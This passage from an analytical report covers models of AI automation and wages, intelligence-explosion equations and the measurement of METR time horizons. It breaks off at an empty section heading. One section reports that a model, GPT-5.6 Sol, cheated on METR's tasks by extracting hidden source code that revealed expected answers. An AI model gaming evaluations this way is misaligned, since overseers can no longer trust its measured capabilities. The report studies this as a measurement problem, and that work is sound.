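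Coey also expects strong incentives to direct innovation at the bottlenecks, whereas in the model a single stock of ideas multiplies the whole curve, so progress raises machines' productivity by the same percentage at every task. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia, provides a mechanism of the kind Coey expects. In their model, machines get better at a task as data about it accumulate. When tasks are complements, capital goes disproportionately to the tasks with the least data, and the automated share of tasks rises towards 100%. Production becomes entirely capital-driven, whereas labour keeps more than 60% of income in Jones and Tonetti's middle ending. This result assumes that using machines on a task generates the data they need to learn it.

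Coey built no alternative model and acknowledged that building one is the harder job. The essay addressed an earlier draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper, but the version dated 29 March 2026, eighteen days after the essay, still has a single stock of capital and no joint production within tasks.

### Wages as the human tasks run out

The hardest tasks matter even more for wages. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task a person can. They rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the amount of computation a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below a complexity threshold and none above it, and the threshold rises exponentially over time. Below the threshold, one unit of capital does the same work as one worker.

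Automation pushes wages up by raising output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, and pushes them down by crowding workers into fewer tasks. For a fixed amount of capital, wages therefore rise at first and later fall, reaching their floor when the automated share of tasks equals K/(K + L), where K is capital and L is labour. Beyond that point, there are more workers than the human tasks need, so some have to do tasks that machines can also do, and a worker earns only as much as one unit of capital.

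Wages can fall suddenly. In an example with ten units of capital per worker and σ at 0.2, total wages climb until machines do about 83% of tasks, then drop by about 85% before the automated share reaches 91%. The automated share at which wages reach their lowest point doesn't depend on σ, but the size of the fall does.

Saving can postpone or prevent this, because new capital makes labour scarce again. Whether saving can keep pace with automation depends on how task complexity is distributed. If complexity has an upper limit, as it does if the brain's computing capacity is finite, machines can do every task within a finite time, and wages then collapse however much people save. If complexity has no limit, some tasks always remain for people, and the outcome depends on how quickly those tasks decline.

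Korinek and Suh derive exact conditions for a distribution with a long tail, in which the share of tasks left to people shrinks by a constant percentage each year. With their simulation parameters, σ is 0.5 and capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run. Long-run wage growth is then as follows.

| Yearly fall in the share of tasks left to people | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
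| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None; wages fall to the return on a unit of capital |

Faster automation is good for wages up to a rate of 9%, because there is plenty of capital for the newly automated tasks. Above 9%, capital accumulates too slowly to keep up, and each further increase in speed reduces workers' gains.

The paper's four simulated scenarios apply these results:

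- Business as usual: the share of tasks left to people falls by 1% a year. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages rise roughly in line with it.
- Baseline AGI: machines can do every task after 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before that date, and output growth settles at 18% a year.
- Aggressive AGI: machines can do every task after five years. Wages collapse after about three.
- A bout of automation: machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail remains. Wages collapse at first, then start to grow again around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated.

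The published parameters imply that the wage falls 64%, from about 1.40 at the start of the simulations to 0.5 after the collapse. The size of the fall depends on the assumed price of machines, and more expensive machines would leave wages higher. One unit of capital replaces a worker, and in this calibration a unit costs about half of what a worker produces in a year.

Even a long tail of hard tasks protects workers only if everything except labour can keep growing. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource such as minerals, with a 10% share of income, capital eventually becomes too unproductive to be worth accumulating. In the business-as-usual scenario, wages then peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. This calculation assumes no technological progress other than automation. If automated research also raises general productivity, wages benefit along with other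 incomes.

Society could also deliberately create a tail of tasks that only humans do. Korinek and Suh show that if people reserve enough jobs for humans, such as judge and priest, wages can keep growing after machines can do everything.

### Why full automation has an ambiguous effect on wages

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025), Philip Trammell argued that economic theory alone cannot settle whether wages would fall if machines could produce everything cheaply. In almost every model, output rises and labour's share of it falls. The wage depends on the product of the two, which can rise or fall.

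He began with a model that has one kind of capital and one kind of labour, in which machines become plentiful but the technology that makes workers productive does not improve. The effect on wages then depends on how well machines can replace workers and on returns to scale, meaning whether doubling all machines and workers doubles output.

| Returns to scale | Machines are good but imperfect substitutes | Machines are perfect substitutes |
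|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Ambiguous | Wages fall |
| Constant | Wages rise | Ambiguous |
| Increasing | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Trammell argued that under constant returns, electricity would become valuable if robots could use it to do human work, because it could then produce so much. He was replying to the common argument that nobody will pay a decent wage for work that a robot can do for the price of a little electricity. Wages fall reliably in this table only if robots crowd the economy, for example by leaving less land and fewer minerals for each worker. Trammell considered constant returns a reasonable approximation for modest changes, since natural resources currently earn a small share of income.

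With perfect substitutes and constant returns, the outcome is ambiguous and depends on the cost of a robot. In one of Trammell's examples, robots can replace workers perfectly, but both need equipment. If capital earns a third of income, firms end up giving each worker and robot equipment worth half the cost of a robot.

- If a robot costs a quarter as much as a worker's equipment does today, firms convert equipment into robots until each worker has only an eighth as much. The wage halves.
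- If a robot costs 16 times as much as a worker's equipment, firms start building robots only after equipment per worker has grown eightfold. By then the wage has doubled.

Trammell also points out that wages can fall under constant returns even if people and machines still complement each other a little, because capital has several uses. He sees economists miss this more often. Suppose one sector uses only machines and another uses machines and people together. As the machine-only sector becomes more productive, it draws capital away from the workers. If capital's share in the mixed sector is one-third, a hundredfold improvement in the machine-only technology cuts wages to a tenth of their previous level. To keep wages steady, the technology that helps workers would have to improve half as fast as the machine-only technology.

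The earlier result that more capital cannot lower the average wage holds when firms get more machines of the kind they already use. This case does not contradict it, because here the technology also changes, giving firms a better use for their capital than equipping people.

### Wages tied to the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reached a more definite conclusion by assuming that a finite amount of computing power can reproduce any kind of human work, even the hardest, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He also assumed constant returns but otherwise left the form of the production function open, so his results do not depend on a particular value of σ.

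Restrepo divided work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work might include producing energy or advancing science. If the amount of it stays fixed, output can keep growing only if the price of that work rises without limit. Supplementary work, perhaps including hospitality and the arts, can stay at a fixed level while the economy grows. Restrepo proved that machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because it is worth less than the computing power needed to automate it.

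Work that machines never take over therefore has a different meaning than in Jones and Tonetti's model, where the last 3% of tasks hold back the whole economy. Restrepo's leftover tasks remain with people because they are not valuable enough to hold anything back. Under a CES function with σ below 1, every task is a bottleneck, so under Restrepo's assumptions machines take part in all of them.

From then on, wages have a ceiling. If replacing a worker takes a certain amount of computing power, no employer will pay the worker more than that computing power could produce elsewhere. Output keeps growing with the supply of computing power, but the ceiling stays fixed, so labour's share of income tends to zero.

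By Restrepo's figures, that outcome is still a long way off. He puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10^21 operations per second and that of a human brain at between 10^15 and 10^18. With 8 billion people, computing capacity would have to grow between 8,000-fold and 8 million-fold to match all human brains. He cites an estimate of 10^54 operations per second for the eventual limit, which would make the human contribution negligible.

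In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) questioned the assumption of constant returns, because scarce materials could limit growth even if computing power could do all human work. They also doubted Restrepo's claim that average wages would be higher than in the world before AGI. They pointed out that he compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated.

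In Korinek and Suh's model, the effect of full automation on wages depends heavily on the starting point. With the parameters of their simulations, a worker earns 0.5 in an economy without any automation, 1.40 in today's partly automated economy, and 0.5 again once machines can do everything. Full automation therefore cuts the wage by 64% from today's level, which returns it to what it would be without any automation.

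## The equation for AI research and the speed of takeoff

Korinek and Suh's scenarios set the pace of automation in advance. If AI systems take over AI research, though, the pace will depend on how good those systems already are, because each improvement helps produce the next. Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean a rise in AI capabilities from roughly human level to far beyond it. A software intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without extra hardware. Whether this loop speeds up or fades out depends on the idea production function, the equation that gives the rate of technological progress for a given research effort and level of technology.

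### From research effort to progress

Suppose A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers. In the simplest version, progress is proportional to both, so dA/dt = δ · L · A, where δ is a constant that reflects how productive researchers are. A fixed number of researchers then produces exponential growth forever. In 1995 Charles Jones, the co-author of the weak-links model, proposed a more pessimistic equation:

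dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β).

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplication. Researchers who work at the same time often try the same things, so if λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δ · L^λ/A^β. If β is 1, the growth rate with the same number of researchers halves each time technology doubles. With any positive β, a fixed research workforce produces slower and slower growth.

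AI research could escape this slowdown, because progress in AI also enlarges the research workforce. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the derivation. Suppose AI systems can do everything that human AI researchers do, and let A measure how much research labour the software gets out of each unit of computing power. With a fixed stock of computing power K, the research workforce is L = K · A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

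dA/dt = δ · (K · A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · K^λ · A^(1+λ−β).

Since δ and K are constant, the rate of change of A is proportional to A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if p is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β. The extra researchers then more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Ord points out that this is strictly a model of a labour explosion, since the same chips run more and more copies of a researcher but the copies never get smarter.

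Small differences in p matter a great deal. If A starts at 1 and dA/dt = A^p, the solution is

A(t) = [1 − (p − 1) · t]^(−1/(p−1)), or e^t when p = 1.

| Time | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22,026 | Infinite |

The three paths are hard to tell apart at first. Each time A doubles, its growth rate falls by about 7% if p is 0.9 and rises by about 7% if p is 1.1. Estimates of AI progress are much too rough to detect a change of that size. The date at which A becomes infinite is also sensitive to p. It is t = 1/(p − 1), which is 100 if p is 1.01 and 2 if p is 1.5.

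### What a finite-time singularity means

The infinite value at t = 10 is a finite-time singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The equation must have stopped describing the world by then, for example because the software has come close to the best that the hardware allows.

The equation can still be useful before then, just as exponential growth describes a young population of bacteria that will eventually run out of food. Suppose A cannot rise above one million, and the equation holds until it gets there. A reaches that limit in about 30 units of time if p is 0.9, 14 if p is 1 and 7.5 if p is 1.1. So p determines how much time people have to react, even when the limit is the same.

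Some measures can reach infinity without anything impossible happening. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which becomes infinite when a system stops making mistakes on a particular kind of task. He thinks the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes with a stated probability, behaves similarly. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test but could still be worse than people at other things.

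### When research also needs compute

The derivation above assumes that labour is the only input to research. In practice, AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power, or compute. Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this need for experiments as one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion.

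One way to include experiments is to use a Cobb-Douglas function, in which research effort is L^a · K^(1−a) and a is labour's share of research spending. With compute fixed, p falls from 1 + λ − β to 1 + aλ − β. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this form to combine cognitive labour with physical inputs and sets a at 0.7, labour's share of research and development spending in US data. AI companies spend a much larger share on compute, which Ho and Whitfill (2025) put at about two-thirds in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, so a is about a third. They found that this cuts the returns to software research roughly threefold, to below the level needed for an explosion.

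If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, p is 1.1 when research needs only labour, 0.92 when labour's share is 0.7, and 0.7 when that share is a third.

A CES function allows other degrees of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025) derived the condition for explosive growth when compute is fixed in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Their results, in this report's notation, are as follows.

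| Elasticity between labour and compute | Long-run value of p | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | 1 − β | β below 0 |
| σ = 1 | 1 + aλ − β | aλ above β |
| σ above 1 | 1 + λ − β | λ above β |

When σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Forethought's note quotes Epoch AI's view that nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, along with a comparison figure of 0.7 for capital and labour in US manufacturing. If σ were 0.7 for AI research and labour accounted for a third of research spending, an unlimited number of AI researchers would raise research effort only about 2.6-fold. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow as ideas got harder to find. An explosion would require a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone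 could then produce an explosion.

### One dataset, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each firm chose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research it wanted to do. If w is a researcher's pay, r is the price of a unit of compute and K is now research compute, this implies

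ln(K/L) = constant + σ · ln(w/r).

A stronger response to relative prices means a higher σ. The dataset contains 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Staff numbers came from the business database PitchBook, pay from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from cloud providers' rental rates.

This version, which measures compute in raw units, gave σ = 2.58, so researchers and compute looked like strong substitutes. But a large model may respond differently to a new technique than a small one does, so researchers may need experiments close in size to the best current models. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version in which the input is the number of these frontier experiments a firm can run. That number is proportional to the firm's research compute divided by the compute used to train its main models. This version gave σ = −0.10. A negative elasticity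 is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make researchers and experiments perfect complements.

| | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate of σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Standard error, clustered by firm | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Standard error, Monte Carlo | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Estimate from 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Estimate from DeepMind alone | 2.30 | −0.01 |
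| Estimate with compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The paper reports standard errors rather than intervals. Adding and subtracting two standard errors, using the larger ones reported, gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for raw compute and −0.9 to 0.7 for frontier experiments. These ranges lie on opposite sides of 1, where the condition for an explosion changes. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but in one of them the raw-compute estimate is 0.89, which is below 1 like the frontier-experiments range.

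One extra assumption can reverse the answer. Suppose, as an invented example, that a firm's staff and pay stay constant while compute becomes ten times cheaper, and the firm increases both its research compute and the size of its largest training run a thousandfold. If research input is measured in raw compute, a tenfold fall in price has led to a thousandfold rise in use, so σ is 3. If we assume instead that research depends on frontier-scale experiments, each experiment is now a thousand times bigger and costs 100 times as much. The firm still runs the same number of experiments per researcher despite this hundredfold rise in price, so σ is 0.

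The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. Using the wrong ratio would affect the estimate of σ only if the true ratio changed over time. The assumption also makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the frontier estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot.

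Their argument against the raw-compute version is weaker than it looks. They argue that if this version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. However, they calculated research compute from training compute, so the same numbers, with the same errors, appear on both sides of the equation.

Whitfill and Wu plan randomised controlled trials. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to keep costs down. Randomising these amounts would avoid the main weakness of the historical data, in which prices, pay and model size all changed together. A cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

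To choose between the two versions, a trial would also have to vary the size of the model a team is trying to improve. If the same team with the same compute makes less progress on a larger model, the frontier version is closer to the truth. Even then, a trial could measure σ only over the range of budgets a company is willing to give its teams, whereas an explosion could multiply AI labour many thousands of times.

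The elasticity might also matter less than either version implies. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments at the same rate as they reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers, both inputs grow in proportion to A. Under constant returns, research effort also grows in proportion to A, and p is 1 + λ − β for any value of σ. In an online discussion of the work, Whitfill accepted, as an update to his view, that substitution matters in a framework of this kind only if some parts of research improve explosively and others don't. However, experiments won't need less compute if researchers always need them to be close to the size of the best models, because better algorithms also raise the standard that an experiment has to match.

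### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

All of these models assume that progress depends on a power of A. Ord dropped that assumption and started from dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any positive function. A small increase dA takes time dA/f(A), so the total time to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level of A to infinity. A singularity occurs exactly when this integral is finite.

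Every power above 1 meets the condition, but f(A) = A · ln A does not, even though it makes A's growth rate keep rising. A then grows as an exponential of an exponential but never reaches infinity. Ord thinks this form could arise if AI researchers learn a little from one another, so that each becomes slightly more productive as their number grows. He admits that duplicated work or ideas getting harder to find could easily rule it out.

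The difference would be almost impossible to see in early data. Starting from A = 1, dA/dt = A^1.1 and dA/dt = A · (1 + 0.1 · ln A) have the same initial growth rate, and that rate initially responds to A in the same way. At t = 1, A is 2.87 and 2.86 respectively. At t = 5, it is 1,024 and 657. At t = 10, the power function reaches infinity while the logarithmic one is at 29 million. Ord concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity from measurements over a limited period without strong assumptions about the functional form.

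He then made a larger change by dropping the assumption that feedback is continuous. An AI system has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can help with its successor. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of generations can fit into any period, and no singularity is possible however much each generation improves on the last. A singularity requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period. (A must also grow without limit.)

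The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AI researchers run on the computers they improve, and take two years to double the computers' speed. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times could fall towards zero. In the explosion he finds more plausible, growth accelerates while machines replace people and generations get shorter, then settles at a fast exponential rate, and finally levels off. Evidence that generation times were still falling quickly, with no sign of a minimum, would count against this view. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

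A minimum generation time would still allow very rapid growth. If the minimum were one week and each generation doubled A, then A would rise by a factor of about 4.5 quadrillion in a year. Ord himself notes that a tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of progress into a year without changing the shape of the curve.

### Cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that some number of first-year computer science students could then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides AI research into tasks that are complements, as Jones and Tonetti do for the whole economy, and gives progress two separate effects:

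- Efficiency: on tasks that AI can already do, the output from each unit of compute grows in proportion to A^η.
- Capability: the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ).

Human researchers and compute stay fixed. In the long run the growth of A again depends on a power of A, with

p = 1 + λ · min[η, μ/(1 − σ)] − β.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. AI can speed up research by using less compute per task and by learning new tasks, and the slower of these two effects decides the outcome. If AI learns no new tasks, the tasks people still do hold up the research. If it learns new tasks but needs as much compute for each as before, the same compute has to cover more work. An explosion therefore requires both λη/β, which Tadepalli calls the efficiency returns, and λμ/[(1 − σ)β], the capability returns, to be above 1.

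Both can be calculated from growth rates. Tadepalli estimates that AI's efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the research staff of leading companies about 2.4-fold. Dividing the natural logarithms of these rates, 0.92 by 0.86, gives efficiency returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Tadepalli estimates that the capability returns are 3.45. The time horizon measured by the testing organisation METR has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software. Tadepalli then uses data on how long tasks take people to estimate that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work still left to humans. That last step relies on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. If the fit includes all tasks longer than one hour, the capability returns fall to about 1.4.

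Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. The middle 95% of draws ranged from 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency returns and from 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability returns. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined. No explosions occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, while 85% of draws in the fastest fifth produced one.

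The 49% reflects parameter uncertainty within one set of equations that omits compute for experiments, so Tadepalli warns against treating it as the probability of an explosion. If research also needed a fixed supply of frontier experiments, and these were complements to labour, research effort would have a ceiling and the share of draws with an explosion would fall from 49% to zero.

Even a smaller change in how research inputs are counted affects the efficiency returns. Ho and Whitfill's alternative measure, which includes experimental compute as well as staff, grows by 1.15 a year in logarithms. Using that rate instead of 0.86 lowers the returns from 1.07 to 0.80.

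Full automation would have the opposite effect. Tadepalli's equation always leaves some tasks to people, but if AI could do them all, only the condition on efficiency would remain. The model also treats AI that outperforms the best human researchers as merely more efficient, so it leaves out an explosion driven by exceptionally good judgement about what to research.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

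Cunningham and colleagues describe the loop by how strongly each step responds to the one before it (its elasticity), without assuming a particular function. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the loop. If the product is above 1 while compute and human labour stay fixed, the growth rate rises as technology improves, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration.

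They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their estimates for the three steps are:

- Algorithms to capability: making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points to the index.
- Capability to research effort: unknown.
- Research effort to algorithms: a 1% increase in effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient. This is λ/β in Jones's equation, and they set it at 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.

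The loop sustains itself if each point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%, since 15 × 0.065 is about 1. For a rough comparison, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points over the relevant period, so the reported productivity gain is about 9% per point. They therefore conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it seems to be strengthening.

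The 9% figure is probably too high as a measure of research effort, because engineers may overstate how much AI helps them and their work is only one part of research. But it is also an average over more than a year, so the recent figure could be higher. If one of the two doublings that make up the fourfold gain came from the last four points, it would be nearly 20% per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the threshold falls to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months. The conclusion that the loop is too weak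 is reasonable on their central numbers, but those numbers are too uncertain to justify much confidence in it.

Meeting the condition once would not guarantee a lasting acceleration either. Suppose a training process has two parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part eventually needs no compute, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary accelerations of this kind. They also think AI progress might accelerate on tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimising code, well before it accelerates on most economically useful work. On the other hand, their main calculation leaves out the revenue from better AI, which companies can spend on more compute.

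Their appendix shows how the equation linking algorithms to capability could change the result. The usual form is capability = A · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. An alternative is capability = min(A, T) · T, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. The two forms give the same capability when A is no larger than T. For example, if A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000 in both. If AI researchers then raise A to 1,000 while compute stays fixed, capability rises to 100,000 under the usual form but stays at 10,000 under the alternative.

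Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones, which suggests something like the alternative. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation, that companies expected to have more compute every year and so looked for algorithms that would work well at large scale. Researchers, human or AI, who knew that compute would stay fixed might look for different algorithms.

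## The curve fitted to capability trends

Some forecasters fit a curve to past measurements of what AI systems can do and extend it, without modeling the economy or the research loop. They don't need a production function, but they still have to choose the shape of the curve.

Many of these forecasts use the time horizons that METR publishes, which Tadepalli also used. METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from a second to more than 20 hours. METR times skilled people on the tasks, or estimates the time if nobody has finished one, and then has each AI system attempt each task several times. A horizon of 12 hours refers to work that would take a person 12 hours, and doesn't mean that a system can work alone for that long (METR, 2026).

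METR makes two choices of functional form to get from test results to a trend. The first is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and relates a system's success rate to the logarithm of task length. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) simplifies to

p = 1/[1 + (t/h)^β].

Here p is the probability that the system completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h · (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours when β is 1 and 1.2 hours when β is 0.6.

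The second choice is an exponential trend. METR plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, so the horizon doubles at regular intervals. In METR's original 2025 paper, the interval was about seven months.

### What moves a time horizon

In March 2026, METR varied the assumptions behind the first curve. The effects were often largest for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that then had the longest 50% horizon, at about 12 hours.

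| What METR changed | 50% horizon of recent systems | 80% horizon of recent systems |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the success curve | Falls by up to 35% | Rises by up to 100% |
| Private tasks only | Mostly changes by 5–10%; Opus 4.6 falls by 40% | Falls for most |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | Falls by 10–15% | Changes less |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | Falls by perhaps 30% (0–60% is possible) | Rises by perhaps 20% (0–50% is possible) |
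| Removal of a penalty on steep curves, which METR had included by mistake | Falls by up to 20% | Generally rises |

METR considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these. Its confidence intervals, which reflect that selection, often extend by a factor of two in both directions.

The shape of the success curve matters because AI systems occasionally fail tasks that take a person seconds. A steep logistic curve implies that this almost never happens, so the fitted curve becomes flatter to account for the failures. That raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR showed this by pretending that Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

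Among the curves METR tried, a logistic curve with the same steepness for every system best predicted results held back from the fit. It gave Opus 4.6 a time horizon of a little over 8 hours. When METR also corrected for errors in task lengths, four different curves gave between 6.8 and 7.9 hours. On private tasks alone, the same four gave between 5.2 and 5.6 hours. With the correction, the selection of tasks therefore mattered more than the choice among these curves. The correction is rough, because METR estimated the effect of removing errors by adding more errors and extrapolating backwards.

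All of METR's logistic versions assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, and their estimates predicted held-out results better on all 12 measures they used. They found that difficulty for AI is almost flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The new curve mainly changes the estimates for GPT-4-era systems and has little effect on those for the strongest systems. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that tasks longer than those in the suite may not follow the same line.

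Tasks of the same length also vary widely in how hard they are for AI, so an 80% horizon depends on which tasks the 80% refers to. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random. METR's own figure was about 15 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied that his similar model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems. He suspected that Moss's result was so low partly because it included tasks whose lengths METR had only estimated.

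Scoring can matter far more than any of this. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
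| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not regard any of these numbers as robust. Every row uses the same form of curve, so the 24-fold range comes from changing the scoring rule alone. But the curve still contributes to the size of the range. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so the two larger figures come from a part of the logistic curve where there are no data.

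The trend across systems also depends on the period it covers. METR's 2025 paper gave a doubling time of 7 months for 2019–2025 and 3.5 months for 2024–2025 alone. Both trends are exponential, but over three years the first implies a 35-fold increase and the second about a 1,250-fold increase. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and found that the trend is also somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more.

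An error in today's horizon has a limited effect on an exponential forecast. If horizons double every four months, the 24-fold range for GPT-5.6 Sol equals 4.6 doublings, which shifts every later milestone by about 18 months. An error in the doubling time matters more the further ahead the forecast goes, and an error in the shape of the trend can matter more than either.

### When each doubling takes less time than the last

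If the first doubling on an exponential trend takes four months, every later doubling also takes four months. On a superexponential trend, which grows faster than an exponential, later doublings take less time. In one simple version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the first three take 4, 3.6 and 3.24 months, a total of about 10.8 months instead of 12.

If the first doubling takes T months and each one is shorter than the last by a fraction α, n doublings take

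T · [1 − (1 − α)^n]/α months.

As n increases, this total approaches T/α, which is 40 months here. The curve therefore has a finite-time singularity, as in Solomonoff's example.

| Month | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8-fold | 10-fold |
| 24 | 64-fold | 415-fold |
| 36 | 512-fold | 3.8 million-fold |
| 40 | 1,024-fold | Infinite |

After a year, the two curves differ by about 30%, well within the uncertainty of a single METR measurement. The size of the reduction, α, is just as hard to observe. Three doublings take 11.4 months if α is 5% and 10.3 months if it is 15%, but the curve becomes infinite at month 80 in the first case and month 27 in the second. A forecaster would have to date the third doubling to within a few weeks to tell the two cases apart.

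Economists had a similar argument about world output. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted estimates going back to 10,000 BCE with a hyperbolic equation, in which growth speeds up as output rises. His median date for infinite output was 2047. Critics, including Ben Garfinkel, objected that a few separate eras of roughly steady growth, such as farming and industry, fit the record about as well. If they are right, the past does not imply an explosion this century, because we cannot predict from the earlier eras when the next one will begin.

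### AI 2027 and its superexponential curve

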